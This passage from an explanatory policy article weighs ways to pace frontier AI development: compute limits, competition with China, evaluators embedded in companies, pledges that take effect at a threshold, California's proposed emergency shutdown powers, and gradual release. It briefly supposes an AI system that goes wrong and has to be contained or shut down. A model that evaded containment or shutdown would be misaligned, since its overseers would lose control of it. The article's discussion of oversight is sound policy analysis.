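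Amodei prefers ability thresholds to limits on computing power, but Diario TI notes that he gives no values for them. Lifland disagrees with that preference. An auditor can measure the computing power a company uses for research more easily than a regulator can decide whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. But a limit on computing power applies equally to careful and careless research.

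OpenAI has published the trend in its models' *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, and proposed it as a common measure for pacing AI development. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards such a measure. However, the trend describes pretraining, so it would probably miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's wider proposal, published within hours of Amodei's second essay, relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role.

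### Rivals that keep going

Slowing one company gains little time if its competitors continue. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and named Elon Musk as someone who would never agree to one. Musk has since endorsed Amodei's essay in a post, but this doesn't commit his company to anything. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic favoured a pause only if several leading companies in several countries stopped on the same terms. Anthropic's present measures don't depend on other companies, which may explain why they are much smaller than a pause.

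Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. A law would bind all the American competitors, but it wouldn't bind China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and benefit from leaks and theft. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow the United States. A limit on American research would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

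That reasoning supports a slowdown of months better than one of years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to take part. He would prefer that the United States pause AI research at once, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then try to negotiate with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

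### Catching up after a pause

A pause can also be followed by a sudden jump in capability. Suppose governments ban new training runs for six months, but chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods. The first model after the pause might be as capable as if there had been no pause. If capability doubles every four months, that model would be 2.8 times as capable as the last one before the ban. The pause would then have gained no time before the dangerous level, and it would have prevented the development of intermediate models in which people could have seen warning signs.

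In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) considers halting AI and resuming later from a worse position a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because governments could adjust the speed as their preparations improved. But he warns that there is no agreement yet on how pacing would work, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready.

How much progress builds up depends on what the rule restricts. The objection is strongest against a ban on training alone, and Lifland's estimate of two or three days for Anthropic's six-week delay is consistent with that objection. Waiting periods and limits on research computing also slow the discovery of better methods, so less progress builds up. Governments could reduce the jump further by lifting a limit in stages. They would still have to deal with chips, because manufacturers would keep producing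 them for customers' use and companies could switch them to research as soon as the rules allowed.

### Incumbents and delayed benefits

Many critics distrust the source of the proposals. Dave Karpf, who studies the public statements of technology executives, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive called for limits on it. He also questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that rules which only companies with large legal teams can afford would let incumbents shut out everyone else.

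Amodei answers that the law would exempt smaller companies. That protects start-ups that build on existing models, but it might not help one that becomes subject to the rules just as it catches up with the leaders. Diario TI reports a more specific doubt, because an Anthropic draft law that became known in October would have overridden state laws, while the November essay says that states should be free to go further.

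Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), offered a different rule in June, under which the company with the best model must not use it for frontier research but everyone else may. Howard opposes slowing down and meant the rule as a challenge to companies that say they want to. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage. It wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing, though Howard claims it would, because the second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one.

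Delay also harms people who would have benefited sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lead to far fewer, and people could keep using existing models. Under AI Futures' second option, customers might get more computing power than they have now, because companies would have to reserve 70% for them.

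### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten the detection delay. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. According to Infobae, his September essay promised them desks, badges, company computers and access like that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that made it look bad. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

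If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and is tested for every six, it can grow 3.4-fold before decision-makers hear of it. If an evaluator inside the company notices it and tells them within a month, the ability grows by less than a fifth. Evaluators would also see how the company trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, including the 14-day wait.

Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR and has begun working with embedded evaluators. The company redacted parts of METR's November study, which showed the limits of this access. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators everything an employee would see, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

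Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that can dismiss them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's experts therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke their licences.

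The same experts propose cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. These measures matter because an evaluator's discovery ends the detection delay only if someone who can act learns of it.

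Companies can treat required reports as a formality. thezvi supports Amodei's call for compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from the policy it actually follows. Officials also need enough skilled staff to understand the reports. The think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

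### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

The quickest response is one that people have agreed on beforehand. In the power-station example, suppose a law already requires the developer to stop improving its model when the score reaches 8, half the dangerous level. The score reaches 8 in month 18. If testers report it a month later and the developer needs another month to comply, work stops in month 20, when the score is about 10. That is four months before the blackout would have become possible, in month 24.

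AI companies once promised something similar in their safety policies. Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, when a new version of its policy took effect. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer applies in a close race, when people would most want it because companies have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

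Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But that is an argument for binding everyone by law, an idea Amodei returns to in his fifth element. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

Even with a threshold set in law, someone would have to decide when a company had crossed it. Anthropic took until November to declare that it had met its own threshold for automated research, and researchers disagree about when it met the threshold. Triggers that auditors can observe directly, such as a model's age or the share of computing power spent on research, avoid most of that dispute, but they are less directly related to the danger.

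### Emergency powers

Officials can act faster if they already have the power to do so. In November, California proposed emergency shutdown orders for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, so that such an order could be carried out.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a further power, to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The summary doesn't set a cap. A regulator with this power could introduce a waiting period or a computing limit without going back to the legislature. None of this is law yet, though state legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The revised FRONTIER Act in Congress would let California keep any emergency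 powers it adopted. A shutdown order can't stop people from running a stolen copy or an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

Le Pogam mainly objects that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy and none to the officials who would have the power to block it. An official could threaten to shut down a company for political reasons, or favour its rival. Amodei does want blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers them to letting companies judge the risks of their own products.

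A law that lets officials delay or shut down AI can be written to limit abuse of that power. A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could delay expansions of AI capability, but only in limited circumstances and on set timelines, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Its emergency orders would be for imminent catastrophic harm. Legislatures can also make each order expire after a few weeks unless a court or the legislature renews it, so that officials need new evidence to justify a long shutdown.

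Rules that expire or update also help when a legislature has to act on weak evidence. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period without a new law. AI Futures would adjust its computing shares as measurements came in. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider an outdated rule, but it can remove a good one if they are too busy or divided to renew it. An agency that can change the numbers avoids that risk but needs closer supervision.

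### Gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that society adapts best if companies release AI early and often. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that this gives people and institutions time to understand each system, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and put rules in place, while the developer learns from real use. Without public releases, he suggested, the world would have to adjust to powerful AI all at once.

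If abilities double every four months, quarterly releases each bring the public a 1.7-fold improvement, while yearly releases each bring an eightfold one. Regular releases also let outsiders check a developer's claims, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6.

Critics reply that releases speed up the process they are supposed to make manageable. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 drew money and competitors into the field, and Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also objected in March 2025 that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify caution. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Learning from experience works for small, reversible harms, but it works badly for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

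Gradual release also prepares people only for the models they can use. If a company keeps its best systems for its own research, the public may be adapting to one generation while the company is already using a model two generations ahead. Anthropic's current hold on new releases has this drawback, although it protects people from misuse. The hold may also slow competitors trying to catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that if learning from American models gives Chinese developers about six months of progress, and American companies hold each model back six months longer, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' developers may hardly change.
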